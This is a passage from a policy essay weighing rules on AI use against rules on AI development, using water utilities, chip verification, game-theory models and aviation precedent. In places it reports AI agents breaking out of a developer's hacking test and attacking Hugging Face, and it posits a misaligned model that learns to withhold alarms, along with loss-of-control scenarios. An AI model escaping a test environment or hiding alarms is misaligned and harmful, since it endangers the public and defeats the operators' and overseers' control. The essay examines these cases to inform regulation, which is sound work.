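Perault observes that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a new regulation, while start-ups cannot. If rules on development drive small developers out, customers will have fewer models to choose from. Howard similarly predicted that liability would leave only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to create general-purpose tools.

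A size threshold resolves most of this objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier AI. Their proposed spending trigger would exempt all but the richest start-ups, and California already imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with high revenue. But Ball warns that a threshold based on the properties of today's frontier models will eventually cover smaller companies, which could still cause the harm that Perault fears.

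#### The reach of HB 1709

Use-based rules can burden far more companies than rules on development. For example, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions affecting people's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that it included many small choices leading up to the final one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting it. The same could have applied if the employer had asked a language model to help draft the job description. A small business is an odd choice of example because the bill exempted small businesses, but a company with a thousand employees would have had the same problem.

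The bill also expected companies to answer technical questions about AI systems that even expert researchers might struggle with, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Some companies would have given up on AI. Others would have left every decision about it to senior managers, although the researcher Jeffrey Ding has found that new general-purpose technologies generally spread better when many people can experiment with them. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills with the same basic framework.

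A rule on use could cost more in total than a rule on development. For example, if a rule on use cost 100,000 employers $5,000 a year each, the total would be $500 million a year, while a rule on development that cost ten developers $10 million each would total $100 million. Ball had already agreed, in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, that rules based on use may sound friendlier to markets but often reach much further.

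HB 1709 is a poor guide to rules on infrastructure, however, because it covered banking, insurance, health care, education and employment. A rule on AI that operates circuit breakers would cover only companies that have circuit breakers. The Texas bill shows that rules on use can be burdensome, and that the burden depends heavily on how legislators define the use.

#### Open models

A size threshold helps open models much less, since anyone can download them. If a law required every large developer to monitor how people use its models and to keep the safeguards in place, it would in effect ban large companies from releasing open models.

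Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging an open model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technology. A research collaboration they joined found that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The cybersecurity finding is old for this field, as it came more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

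In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change. The objection about burdens therefore still applies to open models. A legislature has to decide whether it is willing to restrict their release, because exempting small companies won't settle that question.

#### Cato's objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has objected more to conflicting and rigid rules on frontier AI than to federal rules as such. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) assesses a proposal by Senator Cantwell and concludes that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

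After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) called for "sensible, light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". Londono explained in the Washington Examiner that a light touch still allows the government to act, but avoids rigid rules that could stifle the technology before people fully understand its benefits. A short federal law requiring a few large developers to report serious incidents might meet these conditions, even though it would be a rule on development.

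### No country can control development worldwide

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) gives the most careful version of the global argument. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders. But researchers in dozens of countries develop more capable AI with published methods and chips that anyone can buy, and Koonin expects three problems to defeat any attempt to restrain that development globally.

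One problem with regulating AI development is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit enrichment plants and count nuclear material. According to Koonin, a data centre that trains a language model looks from outside like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who has a model can copy it in seconds. Even biological weapons are easier to detect, because companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences.

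Koonin argues that national self-interest leads countries to keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires more, and gives climate treaties as an example. AI also offers military advantages, so a country that stopped while its rivals continued would become weaker. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if America paused and China carried on, the danger of rogue AI might remain as great as before but come from Chinese models, which would eventually overtake American ones.

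The third problem Koonin raises is that AI has so many benefits. Most countries gave up little by deciding not to build nuclear weapons, but restricting AI development could mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reason to object, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long.

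Yet Koonin would regulate development as well as uses. Frontier developers in the United States would have to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and show them in confidence to a government body. That body could make developers reduce a risk before it became a public crisis. Koonin accepts that such requirements can turn into empty paperwork. But their domestic benefits do not depend on restraining the rest of the world. If OpenAI had monitored its hacking test properly in July, Hugging Face would have been safer whatever Chinese developers were doing.

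The global argument is therefore much stronger against a worldwide limit on development than against domestic duties. Developers might move abroad to avoid strict duties, as Koonin warns, but few seem likely to leave because they must keep records and show them to an official.

#### Checking chips and data centres

Koonin may also be too pessimistic about verification. Koonin's examples of undetectable training include a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a rented cluster. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the EU's threshold and California's. Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Inspectors could count these chips, because a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced ones and most of the world's AI computing power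 is in relatively few large data centres.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how two rival governments could check each other's compliance. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Future chips might report their location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers around the world. Someone could fake the location by extracting a chip's secret key, so manufacturers would have to make the chips hard to tamper with.

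The inspectors would next have to show that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. One method is *compute accounting*, in which the data centre records what its chips do and the inspectors check the records, for instance by rerunning some of the jobs. If they can account for enough of the chips' time, too little remains for a banned run.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A banned run would need

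10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Inspectors who account for more than 68% of them can be sure that no banned run took place there in that time. But if five such data centres secretly split a banned run, each would need to hide only 14 million chip-hours, so the inspectors would have to account for about 94% of the chip-hours at every site.

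Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, training an equally capable model three years later would take only about 2.6 million chip-hours. The treaty would have to lower its limit to match, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of the time at each of the five sites.

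A cheaper approach, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little more than text, but it could not efficiently join others in a large training run. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could also help, and have worked for other kinds of agreement.

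Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice. Most of the methods they examined still need years of research, but inspectors with wider access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. They address Koonin's verification problem but assume governments have already overcome the problem of self-interest.

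Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the opportunity is disappearing. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places, and companies are learning to train models across several sites. Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Running a model also takes only a few chips, even if training it took tens of thousands.

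For now, Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated and researching ways to monitor them. These steps would let governments impose restraint later without imposing it now. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett wants governments to act early. That is reasonable if the burden of preparing is small, and for chip tracking it may well be. Full restraint would be much more burdensome, since it would probably require governments to restrict AI research and regularly interview researchers about their work.

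Barnett's plan partly addresses Koonin's point about benefits, because people could still use existing AI while governments limited the training of more capable models. A hospital would keep the diagnostic system it had, but might have to wait for a better one. On self-interest, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. But Barnett admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections of AI today.

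Even perfect verification would establish only how much training took place, so it would not reveal a mistake like Google's misplaced penalty.

### Malfunction and loss of control

The case for regulating uses alone is strongest for malfunctions, many of which depend on context, as with the swapped sensors and the pump schedule that left out the fire brigade. A utility can prevent or contain such malfunctions without knowing how the developer trained the model. Another advantage, drawn from Koonin's argument, is that an American rule on waterworks applies to a Chinese model as fully as to a Californian one, whereas American officials would struggle to supervise training in China. Existing law helps less, since it mostly compensates victims afterwards. None of this helps a utility find a fault that came with the model, or learn that 19 other utilities have the same one.

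The premises give much weaker support for regulating uses alone when the danger is loss of control. In July, the context that mattered was OpenAI's own test environment, so the premise about context supports regulating the developer. The objection about small companies hardly applies to a developer that can run tens of thousands of agents at once. Existing law did eventually lead to a lawsuit, but after a permanent loss of control there might be nobody able to bring one. Koonin's argument does show that American rules on development would do little about the danger from foreign developers. That might justify a treaty or stronger defences, but it would be a poor reason to exempt American companies.

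A defender of rules on use could instead deny that loss of control is a serious danger. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, another article from Cato, says there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. If loss of control is extremely unlikely, rules designed to prevent it will achieve little. But showing that it is unlikely would need separate evidence, because someone could accept all four premises and still think loss of control likely.

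## How the two kinds of rule work together

A water utility can correct swapped sensors and a developer can repair a fault in a model's training, but neither can fix the other's problem. Rules on use and rules on development therefore tend to miss different problems, and a legislature can use one to cover some of what the other misses.

### Who can see a failure and who can fix it

The table takes five kinds of failure, with the waterworks as the main example.

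| Failure | Who can see it | Who can fix it | Which rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad integration: an engineer swaps two chlorine sensors | The utility, by testing the sensors | The utility or its supplier | Rules on use |
| Unfamiliar conditions: a storm unlike any in the records | The utility, once the storm arrives; the developer or supplier, if it thought to test for storms | The utility, by taking over from the AI; later the developer or supplier, by retraining the model | Mainly rules on use |
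| Shared model fault: 20 utilities have the same flaw | The developer, if the utilities report their failures; each utility sees only its own | The developer | Rules on development, though rules on use can limit the harm at each site |
| Misalignment: a model has learned to withhold alarms | The developer, perhaps, from training records and the model's written reasoning | The developer; the utility can only limit what the model controls | Rules on development, with the same limits at each site |
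| Failure during development: agents break out of a test | The developer, or whoever the agents attack | The developer | Rules on development |

Real failures often belong in more than one row. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could score well by picking out patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Hospitals could count the missed cases but needed Epic to change the model.

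Today's rules on development would not cover a tool like Epic's, because training it takes a tiny fraction of the computation that triggers them. The same is true of much of the AI in infrastructure, such as a demand forecaster trained on one utility's records. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would aim the law at large developers, leave open how to regulate systems that perform a single task. A rule on use may be the only AI rule that applies to such systems.

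Rules on use can miss the developers of general-purpose models. According to an article in Lawfare, American agencies typically do not regulate the companies that provide these models, and at most indirectly regulate suppliers whose products serve a regulated activity. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. A water regulator with similar powers could inspect all 20 utilities that share a faulty model and still have no authority over its developer.

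*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing the risks in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that frontier developers can't and shouldn't have to do it alone. Sharing the task need not mean more law for everyone. Howell writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and in September her *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) urged AI leaders to find solutions themselves and not leave the problem to politicians.

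People who protect infrastructure also put much of the risk on the operators' side. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, summarises reports on five sectors, all of which place the risk mainly in the "operating envelope" around a model rather than in the model itself. These reports are good evidence about the top two rows of the table, but weaker evidence about shared faults and misalignment, which are hard for people at a single plant to see.

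Clinton also found that all five sectors reported almost identical gaps, and questions whether governments should keep making policy sector by sector. The case for keeping the sector agencies is still strong. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) points out that their staff have experience in particular fields, such as energy. Someone who has inspected waterworks for 20 years is more likely to ask about the fire brigade's reserve than someone who evaluates language models. Since the gaps are so similar, the agencies could probably share one set of rules on matters like access and logging, and each write its own rules on sector-specific hazards such as chlorine.

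### Expected harm in an invented example

An example with invented numbers makes the case for having both kinds of rule clearer. Suppose 100 sites use AI. A failure at any of the ten most dangerous would do 100 units of harm, and a failure at any of the other 90 would do 1 unit. Each site has a 1% chance of failing each year. There is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a loss of control that begins outside any regulated use and does 10,000 units of harm.

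Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the average harm to expect in a year:

(10 × 100 × 0.01) + (90 × 1 × 0.01) + (10,000 × 0.001) = 10 + 0.9 + 10 = 20.9

A rule on use could bar AI from the ten dangerous sites. Rules on development might instead halve both probabilities.

| Rules in force | Ten dangerous sites | Other 90 sites | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 20.9 |
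| Ban at the ten sites | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Rules on development | 5 | 0.45 | 5 | 10.45 |
| Both | 0 | 0.45 | 5 | 5.45 |

The ban and the rules on development each roughly halve the harm, and together they remove about three quarters of it. The ban does nothing about loss of control, and the rules on development leave half the danger at the ten sites.

Rules on development come out slightly ahead of the ban, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse that. The rules do better only if they cut both probabilities by at least 48%. The ban would also come out ahead if the chance of losing control were 0.09% a year instead of 0.1%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of ten. The next table shows how some larger changes affect the two totals.

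| Change to the example | Harm left by the ban | Harm left by rules on development |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.9 | 10.45 |
| Rules on development cut both probabilities by only 45% | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| The chance of losing control is 0.01% | 1.9 | 5.95 |
| The chance of losing control is 1% | 100.9 | 55.45 |
| Half the risk of losing control comes from foreign developers whom the rules don't bind | 10.9 | 12.95 |
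| Without AI, the ten sites still fail 0.5% of the time | 15.9 | 10.45 |

The case of the foreign developers reflects Koonin's doubts about restraining AI development worldwide. Koonin also warns against treating "regulate AI" as a single project, because people then take evidence about rules on use as evidence that rules on development are feasible. The halving in the example should be doubted for a similar reason. Engineers can check that a site contains no AI, but nobody has measured how much any existing rule on development reduces the chance of losing control.

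The last row matters because a ban replaces the AI with people and conventional equipment, which also fail. If they fail 0.5% of the time, adding a ban to the rules on development makes the ten sites no safer, because under those rules the AI would fail no more often than they do. If they fail more often than that, adding the ban makes the sites more dangerous.

The ban also gives up any benefits the AI was providing. Without rules on development, the ban prevents 1 unit of harm per dangerous site each year, so it is worthwhile if AI brings each of those sites less than 1 unit of benefit a year. With those rules already in force, the ban prevents only half a unit of harm per site, so the benefit has to be less than half a unit for the ban to be worthwhile.

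Better figures would help. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would probably improve the estimates of 100 and 10,000 more than the 0.1%, because an insurer can work out what a week without water would cost a city but has no record from which to calculate how often AI would cause one.

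### How a weak rule on use can lower safety

The example assumes that nobody responds to one rule by taking less care elsewhere. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari drop this assumption in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to study a regulator, a developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The specialist could be the company that turns a language model into a dosing system.

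The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist makes the product safer still, leaves it as it is, or walks away.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

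In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and a safer product earns more. Let the developer contribute x to the product's safety and the specialist y, so that the final level is x + y. Let the revenue equal that level, and let each company's cost be the square of its contribution. With an equal split, the profits are

developer: ½(x + y) − x²

specialist: ½(x + y) − y²

Each company improves safety until the next small improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. This happens at x = ¼ and y = ¼, where the product has a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

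Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5, and places this duty on the specialist alone. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. The specialist will do so, because the work costs 0.16 and brings in 0.2, and a profit of 0.04 is better than nothing. The developer collects 0.2 without spending anything, slightly more than the 0.19 it made before, and safety falls to 0.4.

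Before the rule, a developer who contributed nothing would have lost money by doing so, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer's share would have been only 0.125. The rule guarantees the developer a product of at least 0.4, however little it contributes.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, and one below 0.375 changes nothing because the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. The table compares several rules.

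| Minimum level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

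Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. In their worked example, the minimum is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and the specialist only breaks even. The damage tends to grow with the developer's share, which is worrying if a few developers supply thousands of small specialists.

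A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product as safe as the two rules together do, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of business. With minimum safety levels for both companies, each makes more than it does with no rules.

The companies could not reach that result just by promising each other to contribute more. Once the developer has contributed 0.5, the specialist can break its promise, contribute only 0.25 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The developer would foresee this and contribute less. Rules that bind both companies remove the temptation, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

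They also studied products that differ in performance as well as safety. In one such game, with a single developer and three specialists, a safety minimum for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the developer, lower than the specialists' one, removed the problem.

#### What the model assumes

These results depend on strong assumptions. The companies care only about profit, and each knows the other's costs and can predict its choices. The regulator can measure safety exactly, and nobody breaks the rules. Customers pay more for a safer product. No rival developer can win the specialist's business by offering a safer model.

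The most important assumption here is that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. This is reasonable for chlorine doses after a storm, since either company could test the system on storm records, but much less reasonable for misalignment. If the specialist could not repair a fault at all, the developer would gain nothing by leaving the repair to it, so a weak rule on use would neither backfire nor help.

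The model is also limited to minimum standards, so it does not show that banning AI from ten dangerous sites would make developers careless. If a ban did have that effect, the added risk could cancel its benefit. In the example with 100 sites, this would happen if the chance of losing control rose from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Rules on the developer alone can also fail, in ways that a minimum level of safety does not cover. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, points out that a company that modifies a model can make it more capable or damage its safeguards, and so make the rules on the original developer ineffective. Regulating every such company directly would be hard, because there are many and their number is growing fast. According to the paper, governments will probably need to make the original developer reduce these risks, for example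 by restricting what others may modify. Some of those restrictions might inconvenience a utility that fine-tunes a model on its own dosing records.

### What developers and operators need to tell each other

Neither kind of rule works well unless the developer and the operator share what they know. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that technology and policy experts have urged AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more closely. Cooperation is a broad term, so it helps to specify what each side needs from the other.

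#### Known limits

An operator needs to know which conditions the developer's or supplier's evidence covers. From a warning such as "We have not tested this system above 38°C", an engineer on shift can work out when to stop relying on the forecast, whereas "Performance may vary in unusual conditions" is too vague to use. The EU already requires developers to document a model's abilities for companies that build on it, but the supplier also has to pass the limits on to the operator, and someone has to translate them into terms that a control room can use.

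The developer also needs information from the operator. It cannot warn a waterworks about a weakness in dosing if it doesn't know that any waterworks uses its model for that task. A short description of the task and a list of the equipment that the system can control would be enough. The utility's managers could also use the list to see whether the AI has more access than the task requires, a check that Stix and colleagues recommend.

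#### Update notices

When the developer of the fault-reporting system replaced "urgent" with "high priority", a week's notice and a copy of the new version would have let the utility find the problem before it mattered. Most updates could wait a month, but a security fix can't, because attackers may already know about the flaw. A sensible rule would let developers install urgent fixes at once if they told operators the same day what had changed. Operators of dangerous equipment could then run it manually until they had tested the new version.

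Operators that fine-tune a model need an extra warning. If a waterworks trained the old version on ten years of dosing records, it may have to repeat that training and all its tests on the new one.

#### Incident reports

Suppose a fault appears at each of 20 utilities about once every 1,000 days. One utility would see it roughly every three years and might dismiss it as bad luck. A developer that heard from all 20 would see a case about every 50 days and would probably recognise a pattern within months.

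The developer then has to warn the other users, which none of the three American state laws requires. Utilities will hesitate to report a failure that might lead to news coverage or a lawsuit. The developer needs to know what went wrong and under what conditions, but it doesn't need to publish the utility's name.

#### The power to withdraw a model

Somebody also has to be able to take a faulty model out of service. The developer can do this in minutes if the model runs on its servers, but a regulator may need the power to order it if the developer refuses. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create an emergency shutdown authority, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The rest of the bill would bring much of the approach of the California and New York laws into federal law.

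An emergency shutdown can itself cause an emergency. If 20 utilities depend on the same model, withdrawing it disables all 20 systems at once, just as the shared fault would have. An official considering a shutdown needs to know which utilities use the model and how long each can manage without it. Utilities that can run manually could switch the system off immediately, while the others might keep it for another day or two, with a person checking every dose.

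### Aviation as a precedent

Governments already combine the two kinds of rule in aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an airliner before any airline may carry passengers in it. The airline then needs its own certificate, which depends on factors such as maintenance and pilot training. Both certificates are needed because a crash can result from an airline's neglect of a well-designed aircraft or from a design flaw that good training cannot correct.

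When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can also pass on what it has learned by issuing an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every affected aircraft. There is no equivalent for an AI model that 20 utilities share.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when safety information doesn't reach the people who need it. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months while Boeing changed the design. The FAA had also delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, which suggests a risk in AI laws that rely on developers to assess themselves.

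Aviation is a useful precedent for testing as well. A company needs permission to fly an experimental aircraft, and the permission restricts where and how the aircraft may fly. OpenAI needed no comparable permission for the hacking test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face.

But the comparison with aircraft certification fails in several respects. An airliner has one purpose, so engineers can list the conditions it must withstand and test a wing well beyond the loads it will meet. They have no such list for a general-purpose model. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, after which the design changes slowly, whereas a developer may replace a model every few months. If every update needed a new certificate, the model would already have been replaced by the time the certificate was issued. Letting a certificate carry over through every update would avoid that delay, but regulators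 would learn little from it about the model in service.

Withdrawal also works differently for aircraft and AI models. The FAA knows where aircraft are because each one is registered and has to land, but nobody keeps a similar register of downloaded models.

Aviation authorities also learn from accidents that nobody can hide. Investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders, and publish what they find. If an AI system fails at a water utility and staff dose the water by hand for an hour, people outside the utility may never find out. A legal duty to report AI failures therefore has to provide much of the information that aviation authorities get from visible accidents.

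The best parts to borrow are probably the separate duties for makers and operators, and the directive that applies to every user of a faulty design. Full certification before release would be much harder to apply to general-purpose models. A regulator could still certify a narrower product, such as a dosing system that uses one fixed version of a model for one task.

### The cost of duplicated duties

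Two sets of rules can make people do the same work twice. Suppose a general evaluation of a model costs $2 million and a test at one waterworks costs $50,000. If each of 20 utilities had to do both, the total would be $41 million. If the developer did the general evaluation once and shared the results, and each utility did only its own test, the total would be $3 million. A small utility could not afford its own general evaluation, and would either give up the AI or falsely certify that it had done one.

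But some repeated testing is useful. If the developer's test misses one dangerous fault in ten, and a utility's own test also misses one in ten, the two together miss only one in 100, provided that a fault missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. A utility that reran the developer's test would miss the same faults again. A legislature should therefore ask operators to test what the developer could not, such as how the system performs with local sensors and in local storms.

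The overlap also affects whether a second set of rules is worth having. In the example with 100 sites, the ban alone prevents 10 units of harm and the rules on development alone prevent 10.45, but together they prevent only 15.45, because both prevent some of the same failures at the ten dangerous sites. Once the ban is in force, adding the rules on development prevents another 5.45 units. If complying with the rules on development costs the equivalent of 7 units a year, they are worth having alone but not in addition to the ban.

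A legislature in that position could make the rules on development cheaper instead of giving them up. Nearly all of their remaining value, 5 of the 5.45 units, comes from preventing loss of control. The legislature could therefore keep developers' duties on security, internal use and monitoring, and drop some of the tests for ordinary mistakes at sites where AI is banned.

Paperwork is easier to reduce than testing. A developer may soon have to report a serious incident to California, New York and Illinois, whose deadlines are not all the same, and the utility where it happened may also have to report to its own regulator. A single form, due by the shortest deadline and forwarded by the first office to the others, would satisfy all of them. The Regulatory Review notes that some existing regulations may no longer fit the technology, so the introduction of new AI duties is also a good time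 to review old ones.

### Resilience when both rules fail

With both kinds of rule, the example still has 5.45 units of expected harm. Some failures will come from faults that nobody foresaw, or from developers and operators who broke the law. Resilience means limiting the damage from such failures and recovering from them quickly.

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper calls for protection to be in place before AI is so deeply embedded in infrastructure that fixing problems or reversing course could be prohibitively expensive.

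One reason given for urgency is that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. A grid company may use AI to manage the supply of electricity, but the AI runs in a data centre that needs electricity, water and a telecommunications link. If the company relies on that AI to plan how to restore power after a blackout, a blackout that cuts off the data centre also makes the plan unavailable. Backup generators at the data centre would help only if the telecommunications link to the company also had power. A printed restoration plan, and engineers who have practised it, would need neither the data centre nor the link.

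Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in time. This would weaken the manual fallback that rules on use depend on.

Market concentration makes the problem worse. In 2024 the same authors studied the risks of relying on a handful of large cloud companies, and they see several big cloud outages since then as confirmation of those risks. AI investment is now also going to a handful of companies. A utility that buys AI from one of them and keeps its emergency plans on that company's servers could lose both in one outage.

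In the example, resilience might reduce harm almost as much as a ban. Suppose rules on development are in force and the government allows AI at the ten dangerous sites, but requires each to keep a tested manual backup that prevents 90% of the harm when the AI fails. The total is then 5.95 units, compared with 5.45 under a ban, and the sites keep the benefits of the AI. However, the backup has to work when it is needed. If it prevented only half the harm, the total would be 7.95 units.

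Resilience can also reduce harm from AI that a utility never chose to use, since a manual backup works just as well after an outside attack. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that keeping infrastructure running should be a central aim of American policy on AI security. The group held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations, mostly about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. A waterworks that can disconnect from the internet and keep pumping is better protected against both those attackers and escaped agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

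A waterworks might store enough chlorine for a month and train its staff to dose the water by hand, which would keep it running through almost any malfunction and probably a bounded loss of control. It could not protect itself against an AI system that nobody could ever stop, because it can recover only once the failure ends.
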